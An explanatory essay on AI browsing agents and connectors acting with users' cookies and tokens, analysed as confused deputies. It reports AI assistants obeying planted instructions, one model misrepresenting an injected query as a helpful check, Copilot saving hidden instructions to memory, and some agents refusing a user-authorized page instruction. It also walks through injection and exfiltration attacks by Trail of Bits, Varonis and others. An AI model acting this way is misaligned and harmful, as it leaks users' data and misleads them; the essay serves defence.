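# Long-lived sessions and ambient authority as attack surfaces in AI assistants

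## How an AI assistant comes to act with its user's access

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs built around a large language model, a system trained to continue text. Early assistants only answered questions. Current ones also open web pages, fill in forms, read email and change records at other companies' services. They do most of this with access the user set up earlier, such as a browser already signed in to a shop or a calendar permission the user granted once and forgot about.

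The same assistants also read text written by strangers, such as web pages and incoming mail, and sometimes follow instructions they find there. When they do, they act with the user's access. A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can influence it, and for a signed-in assistant this includes nearly everything the assistant reads. The danger is greater because the access applies to requests automatically and often lasts well beyond the task for which the user needed it.

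### Sessions, cookies and tokens

A web server handles each request separately and has no built-in way to tell that two requests come from the same person. Without sessions, a user would have to log in again at every click. A session is the period in which a service treats requests as coming from a user who has already logged in. According to *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, a session starts when the user proves their identity and lasts until a logout, a timeout or some other event ends it. During the session, the user's software and the service share a secret, and the service accepts possession of that secret in place of the password. NIST prefers this to constant password prompts because people find ways around the prompts.

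In a browser, the secret is usually a session cookie. After login, the server sends the browser a short random string, which the browser stores and returns with each later request to that site. The server uses the string to look up in its records which user is logged in. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, an internet standard for cookies, points out that browsers attach cookies even to requests that another site triggered. Barth calls this a form of ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to a request because of who sends it.

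Barth adds that encrypting or signing a cookie does not stop an attacker from moving it to another browser and using it there. A credential like this, which works for whoever presents it, is called a bearer token.

Cookies serve a person using a browser. When one service needs to reach a user's data at another, it usually uses OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs photos from a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, the user would have to give the printing service her photo-site password. The printing service would store it and could reach everything in the account, and she could cut off that access only by changing the password, which would also cut off every other service using it. With OAuth, she logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. The printing service receives an access token,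 a string that stands for a particular lifetime and scope (what the holder may do, such as viewing photos but not deleting them). It may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens when old ones expire.

Access tokens are often bearer tokens too. Jones and Hardt (2012), in a companion part of *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use. If an AI assistant takes the place of the printing service, the stored permission is a connector grant. NIST cautions that access and refresh tokens can remain valid long after the user has left the application, and it forbids services to treat a token alone as a sign that the user is present.

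### The agent loop and where the credentials sit

An AI assistant acts in a loop. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a security study of browsing agents, describes a single turn. Software around the model collects the content of the current page, which may be its underlying structure, a screenshot or both, and sends it to the model with the user's task. The model replies with a next step, such as clicking a particular button. The software carries out the step, collects the updated page and repeats the process until the task is done. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) adds that the model typically writes its step in a fixed format, as a call to one of a few functions (go to an address, extract content, type text, submit a form).

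The browser applies the user's access when it carries out the model's instructions. The model only tells the browser to open the mail site. The browser adds the session cookie to the request, just as it would if the user had clicked a link, and the inbox appears. So a model can use an account without seeing the password or the cookie.

Where the cookies and tokens are stored depends on the vendor's design. One common design runs the agent in the user's own browser through an extension. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can work this way. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the extension for tasks that need the user's signed-in Chrome profile, on sites such as Gmail and Salesforce. Anthropic has a similar extension, Claude in Chrome. The credentials stay in the browser's store on the user's machine, and the agent can potentially reach every account the user is logged in to there. The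 permissions that Chrome may ask the user to accept for Codex include reading and changing all data on all websites. The product itself sets narrower limits; by default, Codex asks before it works on a new site.

Alternatively, the vendor runs a browser on its own computers. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its own cookies and sessions and takes none from the user's personal browser, so the agent can reach only the accounts the user has signed in to there. When a task needs an account, the user types the password into a form that passes it straight to the remote browser. The model does not see the password and ChatGPT does not store it, but the model can still act in the account through the signed-in session. That session stays on the remote machine and serves later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. A task can also continue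 after the user has shut the computer down.

A browser inside the vendor's desktop app falls between these two. It runs on the user's machine but keeps its cookies apart from those of the ordinary browser, as OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains. OpenAI also used to offer a complete browser, ChatGPT Atlas, but *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported its closure in August 2026 and the move of its browsing agent into the desktop app. Importing cookies can weaken this separation between the built-in and ordinary browsers. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, about the company's tool for delegated tasks, describes a button that imports cookies from the user's ordinary browser. Every site on the list is selected at the start, and banking and email sites appear first, with labels, so that the user can clear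 them. The import is useful because a copied cookie generally works in a different browser, which is also why a stolen cookie is useful.

A chat assistant with connectors can act without a browser. Once the user connects a service, such as a mail account, and approves the request through OAuth, the assistant can call that service directly. Anthropic tells users that a connection lets Claude read and potentially change data at the service, within the user's own permissions. The vendor usually stores the access tokens. Anthropic keeps those for remote connectors in an encrypted "token vault", while extensions that run locally store theirs on the user's device; other vendors may do it differently. A connector's access is limited to the scope the user approved, so permission to read a calendar doesn't allow the assistant to send mail, whereas a session cookie generally allows anything the user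 can do on the site. ChatGPT may use a connected app, the cloud browser or both within a single task.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an assistant treats text in the material it reads as an instruction and follows it. This is possible because a language model receives the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the words of a web page in the same form, as one long sequence. Developers mark which part came from whom and train models to give the user's words priority over those of a page. Because the marks are themselves part of the input, they make the model less likely to treat a sentence on a page as a request but cannot rule it out. A program can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command, but ordinary language models have no such separate channel.

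An attacker therefore needs only somewhere to post, not access to the user's machine or the agent's code. Shapira and colleagues list comments, reviews, advertisements and shared documents as possible places. They worded their planted text as help with the user's task, in the style of a system notice or a tip from another visitor, rather than ordering the model to ignore its earlier instructions, as cruder attacks do. They report success rates of 80 to 100 percent across their different attacks on four agents from 2025, including OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use.

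Those agents are now old, and vendors have since worked on the problem. OpenAI, for example, gave the Atlas agent a model trained against injections that the company's own automated attacks had found. Travis Media's *Claude for Chrome*, a 2026 blog review, reports that about 1% of attacks on Anthropic's extension succeed. The figures for the older agents and the extension come from different tests, so the difference between them is only a rough sign of progress. Neither company says it has solved the problem. Anthropic calls prompt injection the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser, and OpenAI tells users of the cloud browser that its safeguards do not eliminate every risk.

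### One page, four failures

Suppose a user who buys parts for a small electronics firm is signed in to her mail, a code host (a site where programmers store and share software) and an online shop. She asks her assistant to summarize a supplier's product page. Among the customer reviews on that page, somebody has left instructions for AI assistants to also find a recent message in the reader's mail and pass on its contents. The supplier may not know about these instructions.

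If the assistant works in the user's own browser, it can reach all three of her accounts. In a hosted browser, it can reach the accounts she has signed in to there. Through connectors, it can reach the accounts she has connected, within the scope she granted. She asked for a summary of a public page, which requires none of these accounts.

Four distinct things can go wrong from here, and a protection against one of them may leave the others untouched.

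Forged input is the failure in which an outsider gets a command or a memory entry into the assistant as if the user had entered it. (A memory entry is a note that the assistant keeps about the user and consults in later conversations.) In the example, code on the supplier's page would insert a request into the assistant's own input, and the assistant would treat it as the user's. The note among the reviews, by contrast, reaches the model as page content and does harm only if the model obeys it. Researchers disclosed a forged-input flaw in Claude's Chrome extension in December 2025. According to Travis Media, any website could send the extension prompts as though the user had typed them, and the user only had to visit the page. The extension checked the origin of incoming messages (the scheme, host and port that identify where a page comes from) too loosely, and the attack also relied on a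 bug in a CAPTCHA component. Version 1.0.41 of the extension fixed the flaw.

In in-place misuse, injected text steers the assistant into using a valid session within the user's own browser. The assistant reads the note, opens her mail and forwards the message, or it places an order at the shop. No cookie or password leaves the browser. The request reaches the mail service from her usual machine with her usual cookie, so the service has little to distinguish it from one she made herself. Permissions other than logins can be misused in the same way. Shapira and colleagues describe planted text that directs an agent in the user's browser to join an online meeting with the camera running, on a site that the user had earlier allowed to use it.

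In credential theft, an attacker obtains a copy of a cookie, token or key and uses it from another machine. Following the note, the assistant might find an access key for the code host and enter it in a form that the attacker controls. The attacker would then no longer need the assistant or her browser. Mudryi and colleagues built a working exploit of this type against the agent Browser Use. As a precaution, the agent's software replaced secrets with placeholders before sending any text to the model's provider, but it restored the real values before carrying out each step. They warn that this substitution can insert a secret nobody intended.

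Persistence is the failure in which an injected instruction, or access gained through it, outlasts the interaction that introduced it. Suppose the assistant follows the note and sets her mail account to forward incoming messages to an outside address, or saves a memory that invoices from this supplier need no checking. The forwarding continues after she closes the page and logs out, and the false memory can affect how the assistant handles the next invoice. Codex, for example, can draw on saved memories while it works in Chrome if the user has switched memories on. One failure can also lead to another, as when a forged command starts the misuse of her mail session and creates a forwarding rule that remains long after the assistant's developer has fixed the original flaw.

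## Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A note in a product review can make the buyer's assistant forward a message without anyone breaking into her mail account. Programmers ran into the same kind of failure in the 1970s, and their explanation closely fits AI assistants.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used. It wrote these statistics to a file in its own system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files anywhere in that directory.

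The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked for permission, found the license and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

The customer never had permission to change the billing file. Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the license from Tymshare. The programmers meant it to use the license for statistics and the customer's authority for debugging output. But the compiler could only give the operating system a file name, with no way to specify which authority to use, so the system used whichever authority allowed the write.

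The obvious repairs don't work well. If the compiler refused every file in its own directory, it would block customers who had a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused the billing file by name, it would protect only that file, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare tried a more general repair, a system call that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using. A request for the billing file under the customer's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some authorities concerned things other than files.

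Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It holds authority from one party, and another party leads it to misuse that authority. An assistant in a signed-in browser is in much the same position as the compiler. The planted review directs it to the latest message in the reader's mail, which the assistant can access because the browser is signed in.

### Names, keys and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". A program with ambient authority names an object and an action, and the system checks whether the program, or the person running it, has permission. In ordinary Unix file access, for example, a program gives a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. The paper compares this to a building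 whose doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone with permission.

The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer gives the compiler another for the debugging output. The customer has no capability for the billing file and so cannot pass one to the compiler, even if they know the file's name.

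Miller and colleagues separate two properties that this solution combines. The weaker is that a program must select the authority it uses, so none is ambient. The stronger is that naming a thing always conveys the right to use it. The stronger property implies the weaker, because every request has to name something. A program can have only the weaker one. For example, a program that must pick a key from a ring for each door has no ambient authority, but if an outsider names a door and the program tries every key until one turns, the outsider still gets in. Removing ambient authority therefore makes it possible to build a deputy that outsiders cannot confuse, but does not guarantee it.

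Assistants with connectors have something close to ambient authority. The vendor's software holds one token for the user's mail and another for her calendar, and when the model calls the mail function, the software attaches the mail token. The authority isn't strictly ambient, because each request carries a credential selected for that service. But the software makes that selection automatically once the model names the service, so for prompt injection the authority is effectively ambient.

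Barth writes in the 2011 cookie standard that cookies encourage websites to separate designation (web addresses) from authorization (cookies). A browser may then supply the user's authorization for an address that an attacker chose. The best-known result is cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which one site makes the user's browser send a request that another site accepts as the user's own. The standard's replacement, *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), was still a draft in November 2026.

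Barth also mentions a capability-like alternative, in which a site puts a secret into the web address so that nobody can name the page without already holding the secret. He adds that this is no panacea. For AI assistants, a particular drawback is that a model can read the secret address and repeat it where an attacker will find it, whereas the model never needs to see a session cookie. Replacing cookies with secret addresses could therefore reduce in-place misuse but make credential theft easier.

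### Too much access and stolen access

A program can be tricked into misusing its access even when it has no more than its job requires. Tymshare's compiler did have excessive privilege, because it needed to write one file and could write to a whole directory. But Miller and colleagues retell the story without the excess. In their version, the compiler's job includes storing billing information, so it needs write access to the billing file, and the customer's trick still works.

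The same holds for an assistant that only handles the buyer's mail. It needs access to her mail account, and an attacker can misuse that access by planting a note in an incoming message. Cutting the assistant off from the shop and the code host is still worthwhile because it stops the attacker from reaching them through the assistant, but her mail remains exposed.

Misusing ambient authority also differs from stealing credentials. Tymshare's customer never held the compiler's license, and whoever planted the review never holds the buyer's cookie. Even if the mail service made her cookie work only on her laptop, the forwarding would still go through, because the request comes from her laptop.

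### The argument for assistants

The case that signed-in assistants are confused deputies rests on four premises:

1. The assistant reads text that an attacker can write.
2. Some of that text will change what the assistant does.
3. The assistant's requests carry the user's authority automatically.
4. The service that receives a request cannot tell whether the user or an attacker chose it.

If all four premises are true, someone who can post a comment on a website can sometimes act inside other people's accounts. Some of the premises are better supported than others, and a defense can try to make any of them false.

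### Planted text and how often it works

Attackers can clearly write some of what a browsing assistant reads. Anthropic says that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script could carry instructions. An assistant that opened only files its user had written would avoid this risk, but few people want an assistant that limited.

Injected text now succeeds much less often than it did against the agents of 2025, when most attacks worked. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on October 7, 2026 that its model GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection, which arrives in outside content, and 99.99% robust to direct injection. The indirect figure is the relevant one here, and it implies that a little under 3% of the test attacks succeeded. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more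 robust than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, also from 2026, are better still in the browser. No attack succeeded in any of 129 browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder's report on the model's system card, the developer's published account of its safety tests. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

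Zero successes in 129 is impressive, but the true success rate could still be above zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true rate of about 2.3% would produce no successes in 129 roughly one time in twenty. Real attackers also adapt to the model they are attacking, which a fixed set of scenarios cannot fully capture.

Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against an agent operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. These numbers are out of date as a measure of current models, but they show how much the setting matters. They also show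 that the attempts are not independent. If they were, a 17.8% chance would grow to about 79% after only eight tries. Evidently, attacks succeed early in some situations and only after many attempts in others.

This makes a low average success rate less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can try many wordings on his own copy of the assistant and publish the one that works, on a page that thousands of other assistants will read. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from late October 2026. PromptArmor sells AI security and so has a commercial interest in such findings, but the developers' own figures are also above zero. The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form than it had in 2025, namely that some planted text will sometimes steer the assistant.

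### Requests that carry the user's access

Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin from reading or changing content from another. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested what happens to this policy when a browser contains an AI agent. They examined seven products in January and February 2026: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet.

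Their test pages described the favorite animals of a fictional Alice. Different pages and parts of pages listed different animals, so an agent's answer showed what it had read. One page listed pigs for visitors with a particular cookie and cows for everyone else. When an agent failed a test, the researchers repeated the test at least three times in fresh chats because agents' behavior varies.

All seven products read the logged-in version of the page. Atlas in Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT clicks and types for itself, first had to be switched to a "logged in" state, which then stayed on. The agents could therefore read private content, but the experiment could not show whether they read the page already on the screen or caused the browser to fetch it again with the cookie. Only a new fetch is a request that carries the user's authority, so this result is only partial support for the third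 premise by itself.

Four of the products (Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet) also read frames from other origins. A frame is a page embedded in another page, as many advertisements are. The same-origin policy would stop the outer page's own code from reading a frame from another origin. The remaining three products read no frames, not even those from the same origin, but Copilot read open tabs from other origins without asking for permission.

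Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed an attack on Atlas in Agent Mode, using their own test sites and a simplified injection. When the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page, the agent included text from an embedded frame that belonged to another site, then typed the summary into a self-submitting form on the attacker's page. The attack also worked in the other direction, with the embedded frame taking content from the page around it. The second version is more worrying because sensitive sites often block other pages from embedding them, but many sites embed advertisements.

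The other three products that read foreign frames could also type into pages, so they had the capabilities needed for the same attack. The researchers, who had not set out to write sophisticated injections, found none that worked on them. Claude for Chrome could also run code inside any page or frame. In a demonstration, it followed instructions from an embedded frame and changed the outer page, but only after the user confirmed. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords in fields that showed only dots.

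The vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report, saying it contained no full end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner's project page, last updated in April 2026, lists Firefox both among the vendors that declined and among those that had not answered. OpenAI's objection has some merit as a criticism of the injection, which was simple, but it does not affect the finding that the boundary between sites no longer holds once an injection succeeds.

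The results for the seven products date from early 2026, and a vendor can change such behavior with a single update. Chrome gained its ability to fill in forms during the experiments, and Atlas has since shut down. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026, before Atlas shut down, the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, into bypassing their guardrails and leaking credentials.

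The clearest evidence on requests that do carry the user's cookies comes from *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in January 2026. The firm attacked several agentic browsers, which it does not name because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. In one attack, planted text contained instructions for the agent to load a page from a service where the user was logged in. The browser attached the user's cookies, as it did to every request the agent made, and the service returned the private page. The agent then put a detail from that page into a web address and opened the address, which sent the detail to the attacker. Restricting the agent to approved sites did not reliably prevent this last step, because even a failed attempt to look up an address can carry data.

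In another of the firm's attacks, a malicious page contained planted text and a login link of the kind that services send by email, but for the attacker's account. When the user asked for a summary, the agent opened the link, which signed the browser in to that account without any visible sign. If she then entered private information, it would be stored where the attacker could read it. The attacker replaces the user's authority with his own instead of borrowing hers, which works because neither she nor the agent selects which session her requests use.

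So the third premise is true of many products, but it is also the easiest to change. A language model can work without its requests carrying the user's cookies. In Firefox AI Mode, the agent received only the text of the page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarize it. Planted text could still distort the summary, but it could not make the agent open the user's mail.

### What the receiving service can tell

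When the agent works in the user's own browser, its requests look like hers. When it works elsewhere, the service may well know that an assistant sent the request, because a hosted browser sends requests from the vendor's computers and the tokens in a connector grant are normally issued to a particular application. But the service still can't tell whether the assistant was following the user's instruction or one planted by an attacker. If either instruction is to forward a message, the service receives the same request from the same assistant with the same token.

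Even the assistant's software often cannot determine who chose a step. The model produces each step from everything in its input, and the output does not show which sentence led to it. Trail of Bits goes further and concludes that when a chat contains material from several sources, it is impossible to determine which one influenced the output. The service has even less information because it sees none of the chat. It may catch an attack by looking for unusual behavior or asking the user to confirm, but the request itself does not show who chose the step. The fourth premise therefore holds for services as they work today, but it could fail if assistants attached proof of what the user had asked for to each request.

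### Whether a useful assistant needs ambient authority

An assistant needs access to the user's accounts to answer her mail or reorder her parts, and many people want one for this reason. The danger can therefore be seen as inseparable from the usefulness. Trail of Bits' first recommendation is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies, but it admits that this removes much of the convenience that makes such products attractive.

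But an assistant can have access to accounts without that access being ambient. Under Hardy's remedy, the compiler kept the access it needed to write its statistics and the customer's debugging output, but it could no longer write to a file just because somebody supplied the file's name. Similarly, the buyer's assistant would have no access to her accounts while it summarized a supplier's page, and would get access to her mail account when she asked it to answer a message. Trail of Bits suggests something similar, where the user logs in again inside the agent's separate browser when a task requires it.

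The objection still holds for open-ended tasks. If the buyer asks the assistant to sort out a late delivery, neither of them knows at the start whether this will involve her mail, the shop or the supplier's own site. She must then either approve access several times, which is tiresome, or grant it all at the start, which brings back most of the original problem. The assistant's vendor also cannot make websites accept capabilities instead of cookies. It can decide when its browser attaches a cookie, but once the browser does, the assistant can usually do anything on that site that the user can.

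The usefulness of ambient authority therefore depends on the mix of tasks. It adds almost nothing for summaries and research on public pages, and the case for removing it there seems overwhelming to me.

### A narrow token, misused within its limits

Suppose an assistant has a token that allows only one kind of action on one service, and an attacker gets the assistant to misuse the token within those limits. "Ambient authority" may seem an odd term for such a specific permission.

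The security company Reco describes such a case from its test of Claude Fable 5 as an agent in Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for working with customer records. The user wanted a follow-up message to a sales lead. Reco had planted a fake internal note in the lead's record, with an instruction to look up deals with a different company. The model's standing instructions were to treat the contents of records as data and never obey them. The model ran the query anyway and presented it to the user as a helpful check for an existing deal.

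The agent had permission to query deals, so the query broke no access rule. But the agent's authority was still ambient, because the permission covered every deal in the system and the planted note only had to name a company. A capability limited to the one lead would have stopped the query. Trail of Bits found the same pattern inside a single website when it sent a user a malicious Instagram message. When asked to summarize the latest message, the agent collected the names of contacts or pieces of other conversations and leaked them.

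Authority can be narrowed further, until the assistant may only reply to one particular message. Planted text in that message could still change what the reply says, perhaps by making it accept a higher price. The assistant then has no ambient authority, at least over the choice of object, but it is still a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Capabilities control which objects a program can access, but a program can also do harm with an object it is supposed to use.

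Capabilities protect language models less well than they protect compilers. The programmers of Hardy's compiler could specify in its code which capability to use for each output. A model makes that choice each time from text that can include an attacker's, so an attacker can plant text that requests the capability they need by its label. Even a well-organized set of capabilities is of little help if the set is large. Software outside the model has to decide which capabilities the task requires and grant only those, for example by issuing credentials for a single task.

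### A user who says "do whatever the page says"

The other difficult case involves no apparent deception. If the user tells her assistant to follow a page's instructions and it does, it is not obvious that anyone has confused the deputy.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner used almost exactly this request as a basic test. Their page contained instructions to type one word into a text field and another into a password field, and they told each agent to take any actions the page specified. Atlas in Agent Mode complied. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini refused, and one of them said it could not follow instructions embedded in web content. This is weak evidence that Atlas is vulnerable to prompt injection, since the user had authorized the action and the action was harmless. The refusals could even count as failures to do the job, since people often follow instructions on web pages, such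 as when they install software or fill in a tax form.

Now suppose the page says to forward the reader's latest email. She let the page choose the steps, but that doesn't mean she gave it access to her mail. With ambient authority, the assistant can't distinguish between these permissions, so her casual request lets the page use every account in the browser. With capabilities, her request would give the assistant access only to the things it applied to, here the page and its form. An instruction to open her mail would fail for the same reason that the customer's request for the billing file should have failed at Tymshare.

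If she also knowingly gives the assistant access to the mail account, the concept is of no further use. The assistant is then doing what she asked with access she chose to give, and her mistake is in how she judged the page.

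## How long access and injected instructions last

Access that the buyer gives her assistant for one task usually outlasts the task. If something goes wrong, she will probably close the tab, log out and perhaps change her password. Those steps end an ordinary website session, but they may end only part of an assistant's access. At least seven things can last, each with its own time limit, and they end for different reasons.

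### Seven clocks

In the first row of the table, the user logs out, changes the password and revokes sessions at the site. In the other rows, she takes these steps at the assistant. "Not listed" means that the vendor's help pages do not name the step as one that ends the access. Most entries describe ChatGPT, but the memory row describes Microsoft Copilot.

| What lasts | Who sets its length | What ends it | Closing the tab | Logging out | Changing the password | Revoking all sessions |
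|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login at a site | The site or its administrators | Timeout, logout or cleared cookies | Usually no effect | Ends it | Depends on the site | Ends it, where the site offers this |
| Login to the assistant | The vendor; a company may shorten it | Expiry or logout | No effect | Ends it on that device | Ends it within 30 minutes | Ends it within 30 minutes |
| Connector grant | The connected service | Disconnecting the app or revoking access at the service | No effect | Not listed | Not listed | No effect |
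| Job on the vendor's servers | The task itself | Completion, or the user stops it | No effect | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Scheduled task | The user, within the vendor's limits | End date, pause or deletion | No effect | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Stored memory | No time limit | The user deletes it | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Access granted to a third party | Whoever issued the access | Revocation by the issuer | No effect | Not listed | Not listed | No effect |

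A password change might cancel scheduled tasks even if the vendor doesn't list that effect, but a user cleaning up after an attack can't count on it.

Websites keep users logged in for very different lengths of time. Members of the workplace chat service Slack stay signed in indefinitely by default, according to Slack's *Manage session duration*, although administrators can require a new login after a set period of at least 12 hours. Smartsheet (2025), which makes project-planning software, lets administrators log people out after 15 minutes to 30 hours of inactivity. The same limits apply to an assistant working in the user's own browser. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps separate logins, which are fairly new. OpenAI did not let an earlier version sign in to websites, so tasks that needed a login stopped. Users can now clear the saved logins for one site or for all sites.

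A login to the assistant itself can also last for weeks. According to Anthropic's *Configuring session security settings*, companies can cap a Claude login at 1, 7, 14 or 28 days, and the cap applies even to people who use Claude every day. OpenAI shortens ChatGPT sessions for users who turn on its Advanced Account Security setting.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let users log out everywhere at once. According to OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT*, this can take up to 30 minutes in ChatGPT, and OpenAI gives the same figure for a password change. That is enough time for an assistant to do a lot. ChatGPT's list of active sessions leaves out connected apps, sessions at other companies' services and the command-line version of Codex. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, delete its tokens on a separate settings page, according to Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions*.

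A connector grant may have no obvious end, because the assistant's software can keep renewing its access until somebody withdraws the grant. In ChatGPT, the user does this by disconnecting the app. Tightening the app's permissions does not revoke access already granted at the provider, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. A company can stop people from connecting their work accounts to ChatGPT workspaces it has not authorized, but OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* notes that this restriction does not automatically end existing connections.

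Access can also pass from the assistant to a third party. According to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, an outside application can ask for more than the user's name and email address. For example, a website built with ChatGPT can request access to the user's connected apps. How long that access lasts is separate from how long the assistant's own access lasts. An attacker may also steer an agent into approving such a request, or into registering an outside address to receive updates.

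### Tasks that run without the user

An AI assistant may keep working while the user is away, whereas an ordinary web session does very little. A task in OpenAI's cloud browser pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation, but closing the tab does not stop it.

Scheduled tasks go further because they start new work. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a recurring task can run up to once a day on a free account and once an hour on eligible paid plans. Free accounts can have up to 3 active tasks, and the highest limit on any plan is 15. On many paid plans, a task can also start in response to an event, such as a new message in Gmail or Slack. These tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day in total.

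Event triggers can let an attacker choose when an assistant runs. If the buyer sets up a task to handle every new message from a supplier, whoever controls the supplier's mailbox can start the task and supply some of the text her assistant reads. An attacker could do this in the middle of the night and try a different wording an hour later. Some connected apps can also push updates into an existing conversation, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, so an old chat may receive new text from strangers.

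OpenAI has a partial safeguard. An action that sends a message or changes data at another service may need the user's approval, and the task waits for her response. But if she has let an app read data without asking, a task that only reads her mail won't request approval.

ChatGPT may pause a task if it is inactive, if it needs the user to do something, or if the user archives or deletes the associated chat. OpenAI does not list logging out or changing the password as causes. Deleting the chat does not delete the task. Mistral's *Schedule tasks* describes a similar distinction in the company's assistant, where pausing a task keeps its schedule for later use and deleting it removes the schedule permanently but leaves past results in the history.

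Tasks shared through a link are harder to track down because other people can create their own copies, which run with their own accounts and connected apps. Deleting the link does not delete the copies. An instruction planted in a task could spread this way to the user's colleagues, although they can read the instructions before scheduling it. An unfamiliar task is not always a sign of attack, since ChatGPT may create a weekly finance update by itself when a user connects a financial account.

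### Two attacks that continued after the tab closed

The security company Varonis disclosed two attacks on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, that did not require an open tab. Varonis sells security products and so gains from alarming findings, but Microsoft fixed the flaws behind both attacks.

The first appears in Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026). The victim clicked a link to Copilot's real website, and Copilot ran a prompt contained in the link as if the victim had typed it, which is a case of forged input. The prompt made Copilot put some of the victim's data into a web address and fetch that address from the attacker's server. The server replied with another instruction, Copilot followed it, and the exchange continued. In the demonstration, the attacker used successive instructions to request the victim's location, what Copilot knew about the victim and a summary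 of their last conversation. Copilot's safeguard against such leaks covered only the first request, so Varonis got around it by telling Copilot to do everything twice.

Closing the tab did not stop the attack, because the user's Copilot login stayed valid and the job kept running on Microsoft's servers. The attacker did not need a password or a cookie. Because each new instruction came from the attacker's server, inspecting the original link would not have revealed what data Copilot was sending. Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The flaw did not affect customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies.

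The second attack, in Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), also reached connector grants and memory. It again began with a link that contained a prompt. Copilot normally waited for the user to press Enter, but an undocumented setting in the link made it run the prompt as soon as the page loaded. Varonis learned of this setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why such an attack could not work.

The prompt ran to completion even if the victim closed the tab immediately. It could use any service the victim had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive. In a test, Copilot searched a connected Gmail account and retrieved the full text of a message containing a password. Copilot could then send data out by fetching a web address that included the data. Varonis stresses that neither Gmail nor OAuth was at fault, since the user had authorized Copilot to read the mail.

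Varonis carried out the memory attack without the special link by hiding an instruction in a web page and asking Copilot to summarize the page. Copilot saved the instruction to its memory and returned a normal-looking summary. The instruction survived logout, password changes, session revocation and even device re-enrollment. In one demonstration, Varonis used a planted memory to tell Copilot that a known software vulnerability posed no risk.

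The user can delete the instruction in Copilot's memory settings, so Varonis overstates its persistence by saying it lasts "forever". But the usual response to a break-in is mostly to replace credentials, which does not remove a false memory.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025. Microsoft released its fix on August 18, 2026, and published an advisory, CVE-2026-24301, the same day. It rated the flaw critical and scored it 8.8 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the wild, and Microsoft likewise recorded no exploitation. Microsoft credited a Varonis researcher and two other people but did not use the name CoSnitch. United Nations University connects the advisory to CoSnitch in its account of the attack.

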